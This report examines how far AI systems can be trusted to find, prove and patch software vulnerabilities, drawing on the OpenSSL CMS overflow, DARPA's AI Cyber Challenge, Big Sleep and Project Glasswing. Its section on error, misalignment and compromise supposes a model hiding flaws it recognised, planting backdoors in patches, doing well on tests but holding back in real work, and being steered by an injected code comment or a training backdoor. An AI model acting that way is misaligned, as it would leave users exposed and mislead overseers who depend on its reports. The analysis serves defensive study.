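# How far an AI system must be trusted to find and patch software vulnerabilities

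## How software vulnerabilities are found, fixed and disclosed

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its owner does not allow. For decades, people searched for these flaws with some help from tools, and people wrote the patches, which are code changes that remove the flaws. AI systems now do much of both jobs. Almost everyone who uses a computer depends on this work, but hardly anyone inspects it, which raises the question of what could go wrong if the AI systems doing it were not acting in our interests.

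An AI system might find a vulnerability and deliberately conceal it. It might also write a patch that fixes one vulnerability but deliberately adds a backdoor, a hidden way into the software. Even a system that does its job faithfully produces a growing list of unfixed vulnerabilities that a thief or dishonest insider could exploit. How far the system must be trusted in each case depends on which steps of the work someone else can check, and most of those steps are older than AI.

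### A copy whose length nobody checked

On 27 January 2026 the developers of OpenSSL, a free library that other programs call when they need encryption, announced a batch of vulnerabilities. Mraz (2026), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory*, described the most serious of them. An encrypted message in a format called CMS, which secure e-mail uses, can carry a short value that sets up the cipher, the initialization vector. OpenSSL copied this value into a buffer (a block of memory of fixed size) without first checking that it would fit. Whoever writes the message picks the length. In simplified form, with invented names, the mistake looks like this:

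```c
unsigned char iv[16];
memcpy(iv, message->iv, message->iv_length);
```

The first line sets aside a 16-byte buffer, and the second copies the whole message into it, however long the message is. A 12-byte message fits, but a 400-byte message runs past the end of the buffer and overwrites whatever lies next to it. This buffer is on the stack, the region where a program also keeps the address it will jump back to when the current function ends. If the extra bytes replace that address, an attacker may be able to make the processor jump to instructions they chose. This kind of mistake, called a memory-safety flaw, is common in C, the language of the fragment, because C does not automatically check that the copied data fits.

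OpenSSL made the copy before it checked whether the message was authentic, so an attacker needs no key. A crash is the mildest outcome. Mraz cautioned that whether the attacker can also run code depends on protections in the platform and the compiler. An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability, and a zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the people who could fix it. This one stopped being a zero-day on 14 December 2025, when Stanislav Fort of the security firm Aisle reported it to OpenSSL. Mraz credits Fort with the report but does not say how Fort found the flaw.

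### Finding the flaw and proving it

Errors like this go unnoticed because they usually cause no visible symptoms. *Finding memory bugs with AddressSanitizer*, from sergioprado.blog, presents a 17-line program that allocates exactly enough memory for the text "Hello world!" but not for the zero byte that ends every C string. Copying the string therefore writes one byte past the end of the allocated memory. The program still compiles without a warning, prints its greeting and exits.

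A sanitizer is instrumentation, extra code that the compiler adds to a test version of a program to report errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. *AddressSanitizer*, by Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, combines such checks with a special memory allocator that leaves forbidden gaps around each block of memory. The added code checks each read and write, and if the program touches a gap, it stops and prints a report. In a sample from Trail of Bits' *Understanding AddressSanitizer* (2024), a program reads the fifth element of a four-element array, and the report opens with the kind of error, the memory address and the position in the code. The checks typically make a program run at half speed, according to the *AddressSanitizer* documentation for Clang, a widely used compiler. Developers accept this slowdown in testing but seldom in a finished product.

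But a sanitizer catches only errors that occur during a run, and in ordinary use nobody sends OpenSSL a 400-byte initialization vector. Fuzzing supplies such unusual inputs by running the program on masses of generated ones, often altered copies of valid inputs. The better fuzzers keep any input that reaches new parts of the code and alter it further. Fuzzing is inexpensive and requires no understanding of the program, but it has trouble reaching flaws that lie behind other checks. A CMS message contains nested fields, each with its own length, and most random changes cause the program to reject the message long before it reaches the faulty copy operation.

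Static analysis examines code without running it, so it reaches paths that no test input has ever taken. A tool might look for any value that comes from outside the program and is used as the length of a copy without being checked first. It can raise false alarms, because a check three functions earlier may already make the copy safe and the tool may not connect that check to the copy.

A language model can read code more as a human reviewer would, using names, comments and documentation as well as the code itself. This lets it combine facts that a fixed rule would miss. For example, it might notice that the message format allows a vector of any length, that the buffer holds 16 bytes, and that the calling function never checks the vector's length against the buffer's size. It can also suggest an input that would reach the vulnerable code. A column in SC Media, *Teams need runtime prevention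 that stops AI-based malicious threats before they execute* (2025), describes a memory flaw in the database engine SQLite that fuzzing had missed and that Google's Big Sleep system found by analysing the code. Language models can also assist fuzzers and write patches, according to work cited in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025).

Static analysis or a model's reading of the code produces candidate findings, which are suspected flaws that nobody has confirmed. A proof of vulnerability confirms that a flaw is real. It is an input that triggers the flaw, here a message with an oversized vector. Anyone can feed it to a sanitizer build and watch the program stop, without having to trust the finder. A proof of vulnerability demonstrates less than an exploit does, since it may only crash the program. It confirms only the flaw it triggers and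 cannot show that the rest of the file is sound.

### The private report and the 90 days

*Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (Evans, Grosse and colleagues, 2010) describes the two customs for disclosing vulnerabilities at the time. In one, the researcher tells the vendor privately and publishes the details only once a fix exists. In the other, called "full disclosure", the researcher gives everyone the details at once. This report uses "coordinated disclosure" to mean the private custom with a time limit.

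The best-known deadline is 90 days, set by Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers. Its members had previously let vendors set the disclosure date for over a decade, but many fixes took more than six months and some never came (Project Zero, 2019, since updated). By July 2025, the team had made 2,131 reports under the deadline and published 95 of them before users had a patch. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days. These deadlines are not law, and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities from researchers and passes them to vendors, generally allowed 120 days, according to TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines* (2022).

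A time limit makes sense because someone else may find the same flaw. The same OpenSSL announcement covered another unchecked length, in the code that reads PKCS#12 files (a format for storing private keys). Fort reported it on 11 September 2025, and a researcher from outside his firm reported it independently 33 days later, on 14 October. The fix came out 138 days after Fort's report, compared with 44 days for the flaw in the CMS code.

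Project Zero used to give vendors time to fix a flaw and users time to install the patch before it published the details. Under its *90+30 policy*, if a vendor shipped a patch on day 47, the details appeared on day 77. In November 2026, Project Zero replaced this with a flat 90 days from the report, whether or not the flaw was fixed (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). That period will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. AI developers also set their own deadlines for flaws their models find. From January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days for serious flaws it reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

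### Patch, review, number and rating

For the simplified code above, one extra line before the copy is enough:

```c
if (message->iv_length > sizeof(iv)) return ERROR;
```

Igor Ustinov developed the real fix at OpenSSL. A maintainer, someone who reviews and accepts changes to a project, needs to check that such a patch stops the proof of vulnerability from triggering anything, which is easy to test. Valid messages should also still work. It is harder to be sure that no other route leads to the same mistake.

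On 10 February 2026, two weeks after the release, Jan Lübbe of the firm Pengutronix pointed out that a second type of CMS message also triggered the overflow. *OpenSSL Security Advisory (updated text for CVE-2025-15467)* (Mraz, 2026) corrected the description but left the list of fixed versions unchanged, so it seems that only the description was incomplete, not the fix. In other projects, however, Project Zero knows of several first patches that were incomplete or introduced a new vulnerability. ZDNET's *Vulnerability wholesaler cuts disclosure times over poor-quality patches* (2022) reported an estimate by Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative that 10% to 20% of the bugs his programme analyses resulted from faulty or incomplete patches. These figures describe human work and are a fair starting point for judging patches written by an AI system.

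While the fix is being prepared, the flaw usually gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number so that everyone can refer to it the same way. OpenSSL reserved CVE-2025-15467 on 6 January, three weeks before publication, according to the dates in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-15467*. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) received the entry on release day and added a machine-readable list of affected versions on 2 February, according to the change history in NVD's *CVE-2025-15467*. However, Childs complained that vendors often fix several flaws under a single CVE.

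A severity rating describes how much damage a flaw could do and how easily. OpenSSL rates severity in words, based on how the code is used as well as the code itself. Both of the unchecked lengths can overflow a buffer on the stack, but the maintainers rated the CMS flaw High and the PKCS#12 flaw Moderate because programs rarely accept key files from strangers. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) uses a number from 0 to 10, which looks more exact than it is. The CMS flaw scores 8.8 in OSV's *CVE-2025-15467* (2026) and 9.8 in vuln.today's *CVE-2025-15467* (2026). The scores differ because of a single entry, which records whether a user has to do something before the attack works.

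### Why the patch gives the flaw away

OpenSSL released five corrected versions on 27 January, one for each affected series. Most people get OpenSSL as part of other software, and OSV lists separate entries for Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat, SUSE, Alpine and other systems that ship it. The maintainers of each system have to incorporate the new version and then distribute it to their users. Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, calls the delay before they incorporate it the "upstream patch gap" and observes that a vulnerability is fixed for users only once they have installed the update.

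Companies add their own delay because an update can break things. Kevin Jones, head of information security at Bayer, described the usual routine in Infosecurity Magazine's *Patch Responsibility Remains Up for Grabs as AI Unearths Decades of Flaws*. A company installs the patch on a few isolated systems, tests it, and then moves to the machines that face the internet, all within seven to ten days. It repeats this for a great many patches. The security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*.

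Meanwhile, the patch is public and shows where the vulnerability is. An attacker who compares the old and new source code can find the added length check and work out what sort of message would exploit the flaw. Project Zero considers a public source patch "usually equivalent to a public disclosure" even when nobody has marked it as a security fix. Where the source is secret, attackers compare the compiled programs, which used to take experienced people days.

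Language models have shortened that work. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security analyst Himanshu Anand turned the published patches for React, a framework for building websites, into a working exploit in 30 minutes with a model's help, though this is one person's account of one case. Silvanovich considers it reasonable, if imperfect, to assume that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as its patch is published. Cybersecurity Help's *#VU122076 Stack-based buffer overflow in OpenSSL* (2026) records a public exploit for the OpenSSL flaw. Any machine that still runs an old version and reads CMS messages from strangers is therefore easier to attack than it was while the flaw was secret.

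### Error, misalignment and compromise

If an AI system reads the OpenSSL file and reports nothing about the copy, it may simply have missed the problem, an error every human reviewer makes too.

The model may also have recognised the missing check and left it out of the report. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, could hide a vulnerability that is useful to those aims.

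A model may also fail to report a vulnerability because an outsider has compromised it, altering its behaviour either by tampering with its training or through the text it reads. Tampering with training can leave a backdoor in the model, so that it works normally until a certain pattern appears. Altering its behaviour through text, known as prompt injection, can be as simple as adding a comment to the source code that instructs the model to skip the function below. Guo and colleagues count both among the serious security weaknesses of AI models.

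A patch that leaves software open to attack could also result from a mistake, a deliberate act by the model or manipulation by an outsider. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), an expert consultation, lists errors and adversarial manipulation as separate problems that can spread through automated work, and adds that generative AI comes with no clear guarantees about its behaviour. Someone who receives a bad patch, or a report listing no vulnerabilities, usually cannot tell from it which of the three was the cause.

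Tests predict accidental errors better than deliberate ones. Accidental errors have no target, so a system that misses one flaw in ten on a fair sample of code will probably miss about as many in similar code elsewhere, and a second tool that works differently will catch some of those. A misaligned model that can tell a test from real work might do well on the test and hold back afterwards, and a compromised model might pass every test that doesn't contain the trigger. Deliberate errors can also do more harm, because an attacker needs only one hole. An outsider who chose which flaw the system would overlook already knows where it is, while an attacker would still have to find a flaw that the system missed by accident.

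## What AI systems have found and fixed so far

Aisle, the firm that reported the unchecked copy in OpenSSL, says its AI system found it. Schneier (2026), in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, quotes Aisle's claims that its system discovered all twelve vulnerabilities in the January release and that the firm accounts for 13 of the 14 OpenSSL CVEs assigned in 2025.

OpenSSL's maintainers confirmed that the flaws were real when they fixed them. But only Aisle knows how much its system did without human help and how many false alarms it raised. Most results from AI developers lack the same information. They also leave out the flaws the system missed, because nobody has a list of those.

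### A competition with known answers

Planting the flaws first is one way to get such a list. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, did this in its AI Cyber Challenge, run from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a similar agency for health research. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final. Each had built a cyber reasoning system, a program that finds, proves and patches vulnerabilities without human help. The seven systems worked for almost 143 hours on copies of real open-source projects, including curl, which transfers files, and Wireshark, which records network traffic. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. DARPA announced the winners in August 2025.

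The fullest account comes from Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, who studied the systems' code and the organisers' database. They include members of three finalist teams, among them the winners, and staff of Kudu Dynamics, the company that organised the competition. Their account is therefore not independent, but it reports the winning system's failures as well as its successes.

The organisers used 63 vulnerabilities for scoring, most of them written by hand so that no model could have seen them in training. In 16 of the 48 scored tasks, a system received a whole project and could look anywhere in it. In the other 32, it received a set of recent changes and had to find the flaws they had introduced. Eight tasks contained no planted flaw, so a system could score on them only by finding a real one.

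Systems earned one or two points for a proof of vulnerability and three to six for a patch, with more for faster work. The organisers valued patches more because a proof only shows a maintainer that there is a problem, while a patch also saves the work of fixing it. Systems could earn up to one more point by judging whether a warning from a static analysis tool was true. They could also gain up to seven points by correctly linking the proof, patch and warning for the same flaw, or lose up to seven by linking them wrongly.

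Wrong submissions slightly reduced a system's total for the task. A system lost 6% of its points if half its submissions were wrong, and 13% if 60% were wrong. A maintainer who had to read every wrong submission would probably want a larger penalty.

The organisers confirmed proofs by running them. They tested each patch against the proofs from all seven teams, and people examined the patches after the competition. The table combines the scores from Zhang and colleagues with the discovery counts and spending that the winning team, Kim, Han and colleagues (2025), published in *ATLANTIS*.

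| Team | Final score | Points from patches | Planted flaws found | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 171.0 | 43 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 100.9 | 28 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 101.6 | 34 | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 68.8 | 28 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 54.3 | 28 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 14.2 | 41 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 4.9 | 1 | $7,800 |

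The ranking is a poor guide to how well each system finds flaws. 42-b3yond-6ug found almost as many as Team Atlanta, but lost most of the points for its patches because of a fault in the code that submitted them. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on and then largely stopped scoring, most likely because their systems crashed after the compiled Wireshark files took up about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's main scheduling computer ran out of memory. Zhang and colleagues conclude that stability explains most of the difference in scores, and that a low score may reflect an outage as easily as a lack of ability.

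### How Atlantis won

Team Atlanta, with members from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, built a system called Atlantis. The bug-finding half of Atlantis ran several fuzzers in parallel, because each does badly on some kinds of program, and passed useful inputs between them.

Language models supplied inputs that the fuzzers were unlikely to produce by random changes. A model read the code that accepts an input, then wrote a short Python program to generate suitable ones. For an encrypted message like the one that broke OpenSSL, such a program could calculate all the nested lengths correctly, so that the software accepted the message and went on to the faulty copy operation. The fuzzers then altered these inputs, so even a failed attempt helped if it came close to the flaw.

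Other parts of Atlantis aimed at a particular flaw. They picked a suspicious line of code, worked out which function calls led to it, and tried to build an input that would reach it and trigger the flaw. How well this worked depended heavily on what the team told the model. In a test by Kim and colleagues on eleven types of vulnerability, Anthropic's Claude 4 succeeded in 36 of 110 attempts. After the team improved its written notes on each type, the model succeeded in 95 of 110. For command injection, which tricks a program into running an attacker's commands, it went from zero successes in ten attempts to ten. Atlantis ran autonomously during the competition, but only after people had spent two years preparing it.

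When an input caused a crash, Atlantis reran it in a copy of the organisers' environment. It compared the crash with earlier ones to avoid reporting the same flaw twice. For tasks about recent changes, it also checked that the old version of the code didn't crash on the same input.

Atlantis then passed the proof to eight patching agents, programs that let a language model search code, edit it and run tests. The team wrote six of them and took the other two, Aider and SWE-Agent, from other developers. No agent was best at everything. In one trial of seven agents on 34 flaws, the weakest produced patches that passed the automatic checks for 17 flaws and the strongest for all 34.

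Atlantis submitted the first patch that compiled, stopped the proof from working and changed only source files. It did not wait for all eight agents and choose the best patch, because delay reduced the score and a stalled agent might have held up everything else. A maintainer, who will be responsible for the patch afterwards, has less reason to take the fastest one. People later found errors in some of the patches that had passed every automatic check.

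The raw output was much larger than the final count. Team Atlanta's incomplete logs contain 1,003 proofs, of which 118 passed verification and 151 were duplicates. A computer sorted them by running the inputs, so nobody had to review the failed ones.

### Seventy planted flaws or sixty-three

*Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Carney's slides from the ceremony, reports that the seven systems together found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%). The competition's administrator later determined that there had been only 63 planted flaws. The numbers found and patched did not change, so the shares rose to 86% and 68% in the corrected version of DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Zhang and colleagues also use 63, so 86% and 68% are the figures to quote.

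The systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, which is 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those found. DARPA's corrected announcement still wrongly gives 68% as the share of identified flaws that the systems patched. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams found 22 of 59 flaws and patched 15.

All these percentages count a flaw as found if any of the seven systems found it. The results for individual systems are a better starting point for anyone who plans to run only one. Atlantis found 43 flaws, or 68% of the corrected total, and the median team found 28, or 44%.

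Zhang and colleagues tested how hard the 63 planted flaws were to find by running ordinary fuzzers, with no language model, on the parts of the code that contained them. The fuzzers found 34 of the flaws. They found 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow stricter rules. The organisers had meant some of the easy flaws to test patching, not discovery.

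Even so, the systems found 22 flaws that this fuzzing had missed. Fifteen of them were in tasks based on recent changes, which narrowed down where a system had to look. The language models could work out inputs that had to match a text pattern, survive decompression or follow a complicated file format. They did worse when an input needed several exact steps of encryption, since a mistake in any step spoiled the result. Older methods could still handle about half of this test.

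The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18, six in C projects and 12 in Java, with patches for 11. Maintainers had independently found and fixed one of the C flaws. Zhang and colleagues later listed 25 real flaws in ten projects, 12 of them patched. They do not explain the increase, but reporting to maintainers began after the final and continued while they wrote, and further checking may have turned up the rest. The details stay private under the usual 90-day rule, so for now outsiders mostly have to rely on the organisers' count.

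Carney put DARPA's figure for cost at about $152 per success, where a success could be a proof, a patch, a judgement on a warning or a set of linked submissions. The seven teams together spent $359,000, which at that rate would mean about 2,360 successes. That is far more than the number of flaws, so the count probably includes many duplicates (Lacrosse sent over 1,200 proofs of a single flaw). Dividing the spending by the 54 planted and 18 real flaws gives about $5,000 per flaw. That may still be cheap compared with expert labour, but it leaves out the cost of building the systems.

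### After the competition

Organisers of planted-flaw tasks supply the answers and a ready-made way to run the code, which is more help than ordinary projects offer. DARPA set aside another $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important software, paying up to $10,000 per project and $200,000 per team. When this phase ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 commercial and open-source projects, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The projects included Android, Linux, SQLite and Redis, a widely used data store.

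DARPA paid out $830,000 of the money. It had reviewed the teams' plans and followed their dealings with maintainers, so the count of 83 doesn't rest only on the teams' word. But the count doesn't separate serious flaws from minor ones or show how much the engineers helped. The teams had to adapt their systems to real flaws and get the systems to write readable reports.

Operators of critical infrastructure have been slow to adopt the tools. Tyler Nighswander of Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that his company had agreements with fewer than five of them. Some thought their own security staff were sufficient, and others couldn't get permission.

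The software was another obstacle. All seven teams published their code, but more than half a year later Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, found the systems largely unusable by anyone else. Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines in a cloud environment that had since shut down. Chin and colleagues moved it to a framework that runs on local computers, tried it on eight open-source projects and found ten previously unknown bugs, three of high severity. The trial was small and several of the researchers had worked on Atlantis, but others can repeat it because the framework is public.

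### Big Sleep and the flaw that attackers already knew

Google's AI laboratory DeepMind built Big Sleep with Project Zero, and its first well-known discovery, in 2024, was a flaw in SQLite. Google called it the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory-safety flaw in widely used software. The words "memory-safety" mattered, as ITPro pointed out in *Google's Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability*, because Google acknowledged that other AI tools had already found other kinds of flaws.

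In the summer of 2025, Google announced that attackers had known of a second SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965, and were about to use it. According to Techzine, Google's threat intelligence staff had seen signs that someone was preparing an attack but could not identify the flaw, and Big Sleep then found it. Google Cloud said this was probably the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a vulnerability.

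The publicly documented flaw was in how SQLite combines many rows into one result, for example by adding them up. A query could contain more terms for combining rows than there were columns available, which corrupted memory. SQLite's developers fixed this in version 3.50.2 in late June. Google called the flaw critical, although the score of 7.2 that Techzine reported is one band below critical on the CVSS scale.

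There is much less evidence about the attackers. The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use* quotes Google's statement that the flaw was "only known to threat actors and was at risk of being exploited". SecurityWeek reported that no details were available beyond the nature of the flaw and its fix. Google may have good reasons for withholding more, since publishing how it watches attackers would help them avoid it. But this leaves Google as the only source for the claim that an attack was stopped just in time, although SQLite's developers confirm the flaw itself.

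Google spokesperson Kimberly Samra said that the company's AI system, Big Sleep, found and reproduced each flaw in a batch announced in August 2025 without human help, but that a human expert checked the flaws before Google reported them (Dataconomy, *Google unveils Big Sleep AI for vulnerability detection*, 2025). The expert's check makes a report more likely to be correct, but recipients can't tell how many reports the expert rejected.

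Google's *Chrome stronger with every update* reports that Big Sleep found flaws in Chrome's graphics code and in V8, the part of the browser that runs JavaScript. In early 2026 the Chrome team built a new harness, software that gives a model tools and organises its work, and used it with Google's Gemini models to search more of the browser. Google says this later system is more efficient and raises fewer false alarms, according to Paganini's *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs* (2026).

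Chrome versions 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. By the end of July 2026 the year's total had passed 1,800, and SecurityWeek reported that Google had confirmed AI drove the increase. One of the flaws had been in the browser for 13 years. It let code escape the sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer, and it scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

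Google found these bugs, decided which were real and wrote the fixes, all in its own product. It had little reason to make a thousand code changes for false alarms, so the size of the increase is believable. But we can't tell from a count of fixes how many of the bugs an attacker could have used, or how many an engineer found without the new system.

### Project Glasswing's 23,019 candidates

The largest published count of vulnerabilities comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In April 2026 it gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had kept from the public because attackers could use it too. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports the first results, as of 22 May.

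Besides its partners' work, Anthropic had used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The scan produced 23,019 candidate findings, of which the model rated 6,202 high or critical severity. People then assessed 1,752 of those by reproducing each problem and judging its severity afresh. Six independent security firms did most of this work, and Anthropic did a small part.

They confirmed 1,587 of the 1,752 (90.6%) as real and agreed that 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical severity. Of the rest, 165 were false alarms and 493 were real flaws that the model had rated too highly.

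These are good results for a tool that reads code, but the 90.6% applies only to findings the model rated as serious. Nobody has published a similar check of the other 16,817, almost three quarters of the total. Anthropic also projects that the existing findings will yield nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws. The projection assumes that the 4,450 serious findings not yet assessed are about as reliable as those already assessed, and the company does not explain how it chose which to assess first.

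The percentages describe only the model's reports. They don't measure recall, the share of the flaws present that it found. A tool could be correct in nine out of ten reports and still miss most of the vulnerabilities in a project. Unlike DARPA's organisers, Anthropic had no list of the flaws present.

Some of the individual results are public. The model found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices, and built an exploit that would let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine. A fake banking site could then have looked authentic. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-5194 and has a patch.

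Two of the partners also reported specific results. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Mozilla's judgement is credible because it knows its own code and had to fix the vulnerabilities itself. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, about 400 of them of high or critical severity. Its team considered the model's false-alarm rate better than human testers', but Anthropic doesn't give a figure for either rate.

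Anthropic says the partners together found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Unlike the open-source findings, these have no published breakdown of how many were confirmed. The partners were searching their own software and could presumably tell real flaws from false ones, but outsiders have only their word and Anthropic's. Anthropic says it is withholding details because they would endanger users whose software still has the flaws, and it has promised to publish much more once the patches are widely installed.

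Other developers have provided less evidence. Microsoft expects the number of patches it releases to keep growing for some time, but that doesn't show how many of the flaws an AI system found. OpenAI has a tool similar to Mythos, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits told the same publication that a company might spend $50,000 to $75,000 running Claude over its code and get only uninformative bugs. His firm develops one of the cheaper alternatives, and he gave no measurements to support the comparison.

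## Which results can be checked and which must be taken on trust

The security firms that assessed Anthropic's findings confirmed 1,587 flaws by reproducing them, which didn't require trusting the model. But if the model had recognised another flaw and not reported it, the firms would have had no report to check, and their figures would have been the same.

The same system can therefore need almost no trust for one result and a great deal for another. The trust a task requires is what remains after people have checked the result. It is the chance that a deliberate betrayal would pass the checks, multiplied by the harm it would do:

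```
required trust = chance that a betrayal passes the checks × harm it would do
```

If reviewers would miss a quarter of deliberately bad results, and each miss would cost $400,000, the task requires $100,000 of trust. Such exact figures are rarely available for real tasks, but the formula still helps to compare them. A task can require little trust because the checks are good or because a deliberately bad result couldn't do much damage.

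A betrayal here means a harmful act by a misaligned or compromised model. Accidental errors matter too, but ordinary tests show roughly how often they happen. The formula describes the task and its checks but doesn't estimate how likely a particular system is to betray anyone.

### Four kinds of output

A system that finds and patches vulnerabilities produces at least four things, and they differ a lot in how well anyone can check them.

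| Output | What someone can check | What a betrayal could look like | Trust required |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reported flaw with a proof | Run the proof and see whether the program fails | A false report, which the run exposes | Low |
| A report that code is clean | Nothing to run; someone can only search again | The system leaves out a flaw it recognised | High, if people rely on the report |
| A patch | Run the proof again, run the project's tests, read the change | The patch adds a backdoor that the tests don't touch | Medium to high, depending on the software |
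| Knowledge of the flaw | Nobody can confirm that a secret has stayed secret | The system leaks the flaw or uses it | High until users have installed a fix |

A maintainer can confirm the OpenSSL flaw by running the proof of concept, whatever the finder's motives. Using an isolated machine is sensible, because a file from an untrusted source might do more than trigger the flaw. The finder could also exaggerate the severity, but that would mostly waste the maintainer's time.

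Some flaws are harder to confirm. In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security), Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan cite cloud platforms made up of thousands of services running in parallel. A flaw there may be easy to spot in the code but very hard to reproduce, so the operator has to decide whether to believe the report.

A report that code is clean comes with nothing a maintainer can run to check it. A second search that also finds nothing supports the report somewhat, but the second tool may miss the same flaws. If nobody would otherwise have looked at the code, a flaw the system withholds leaves the software as unsafe as it already was. But withholding the flaw does harm if a maintainer cancels an audit because the report was clean, or if the model (or whoever compromised it) later exploits the flaw. A partial report can mislead people in the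 same way, because if a system reports five flaws in a file, most people will assume it found only five.

Unlike a missing report, a patch can make the software worse. It could include a few extra lines that run only when someone enters a particular password, and neither the proof nor the project's tests are likely to trigger them. A careful reader might notice the lines, but few people read patches carefully.

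Every genuine report of a flaw also creates knowledge of where the flaw is, which, unlike the system's other outputs, nobody asked for. The report needs the least trust of any output, but the knowledge that comes with it needs a lot. A maintainer can reject a bad patch or reverse it later, but nobody can make the model's operators, or a thief who has read their files, forget where a flaw is. The knowledge only becomes harmless as users install the fix.

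### The case for starting with bug-finding

Some people think that finding vulnerabilities is a good early job for powerful AI. No single writer cited here sets out the whole argument, but put together it goes like this:

- AI systems will be able to do valuable work before anyone can establish that they are trustworthy.
- Until then, they should do work whose results people can check for themselves.
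- Vulnerabilities are such results, because a proof shows that the flaw is real.
- Finding vulnerabilities helps defenders more than attackers.
- Powerful AI systems should therefore start with work like this.

In *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on AI in national security from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Withers, Kim and Chiu expect trust to replace ability as the main limit on how governments can use AI.

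Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, is the best-known advocate of prioritising defence. In *d/acc* (2025) he proposes "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack and don't concentrate power in a few hands. He wants them to keep people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge", so his proposal suits work that needs little trust.

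Buterin applies the idea to software in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a scenario in which a misaligned AI hacks and outmanoeuvres everyone and then kills them. He thinks cybersecurity will end up strongly favouring defenders, because developers with good bug-finding tools could remove flaws before releasing their code.

*AI Offense-Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* makes a similar case for using AI defensively, and mentions the philosopher Joe Carlsmith among those who discussed the idea earlier. But its proposal is to use *aligned* AI, systems that already pursue the aims people intended. If we had such systems and could recognise them, it would matter less whether we could check their results.

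### Do the results prove themselves?

In most software, a reported flaw can be checked if it comes with a proof. But a company about to release a product wants to know whether any serious flaws are left, and proofs of individual flaws don't show that the rest of the code is clean.

Attackers have an easier time than defenders because they need only one working exploit and can test it by trying it. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, describe criminals who go after thousands of targets at once and accept failing at most of them because each attempt costs so little. Such criminals can make good use of an unreliable or even deceptive model, since a false exploit just fails. The ability to check findings by testing them, which is supposed to make bug-finding safe for defenders, is therefore at least as useful to attackers. Defenders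 also need trustworthy patches and some assurance about the code that nobody flagged, both of which are hard to check.

The premise still holds in a narrower form. A system that reports a hundred real flaws and conceals ten has still helped, as long as nobody takes the absence of other reports as evidence that the rest of the code is secure. Replacing the other tools and reviewers with it would be a mistake.

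Formal verification might make some clean reports checkable. The developer states a property precisely, for example that the code never copies data past the end of a buffer, and a program checks a mathematical proof that the code always has that property. An untrusted model could write the proof, since the checker would reject an invalid one. Bankless (2026), a cryptocurrency news outlet, reports that Buterin now expects AI-assisted verification to become one of the most important tools in cybersecurity.

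He also warns, according to the same report, that such proofs can miss critical assumptions and ways real attacks happen. A proof about buffers doesn't rule out a login page that accepts the wrong password. Guo and colleagues note that the proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took tens of years of human labour. AI may greatly reduce that labour, but somebody still has to decide which property to prove, and a model that makes this choice could pick a property that doesn't cover a flaw it is hiding.

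### Does the work help defenders?

Whoever gets a proof first can benefit from it, but a patch helps only users who install it. Buterin accepts that a powerful bug-finder would do a lot of damage in the short term if only attackers had it. His optimism depends on good tools being available to everyone, so that developers can run them automatically on each change before release.

That condition is important because no user is running the flawed code before release, so it makes little difference who knows about the flaw. The most dangerous row of the table then barely applies. The condition also makes Buterin's argument strongest for new software and much weaker for the enormous amount of code that people already depend on. Even in new software, he expects some flaws to remain, either because it is hard to say exactly what people want a program to do or because security isn't critical in that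 part of the product. He acknowledges that he is more optimistic than most experts in the field.

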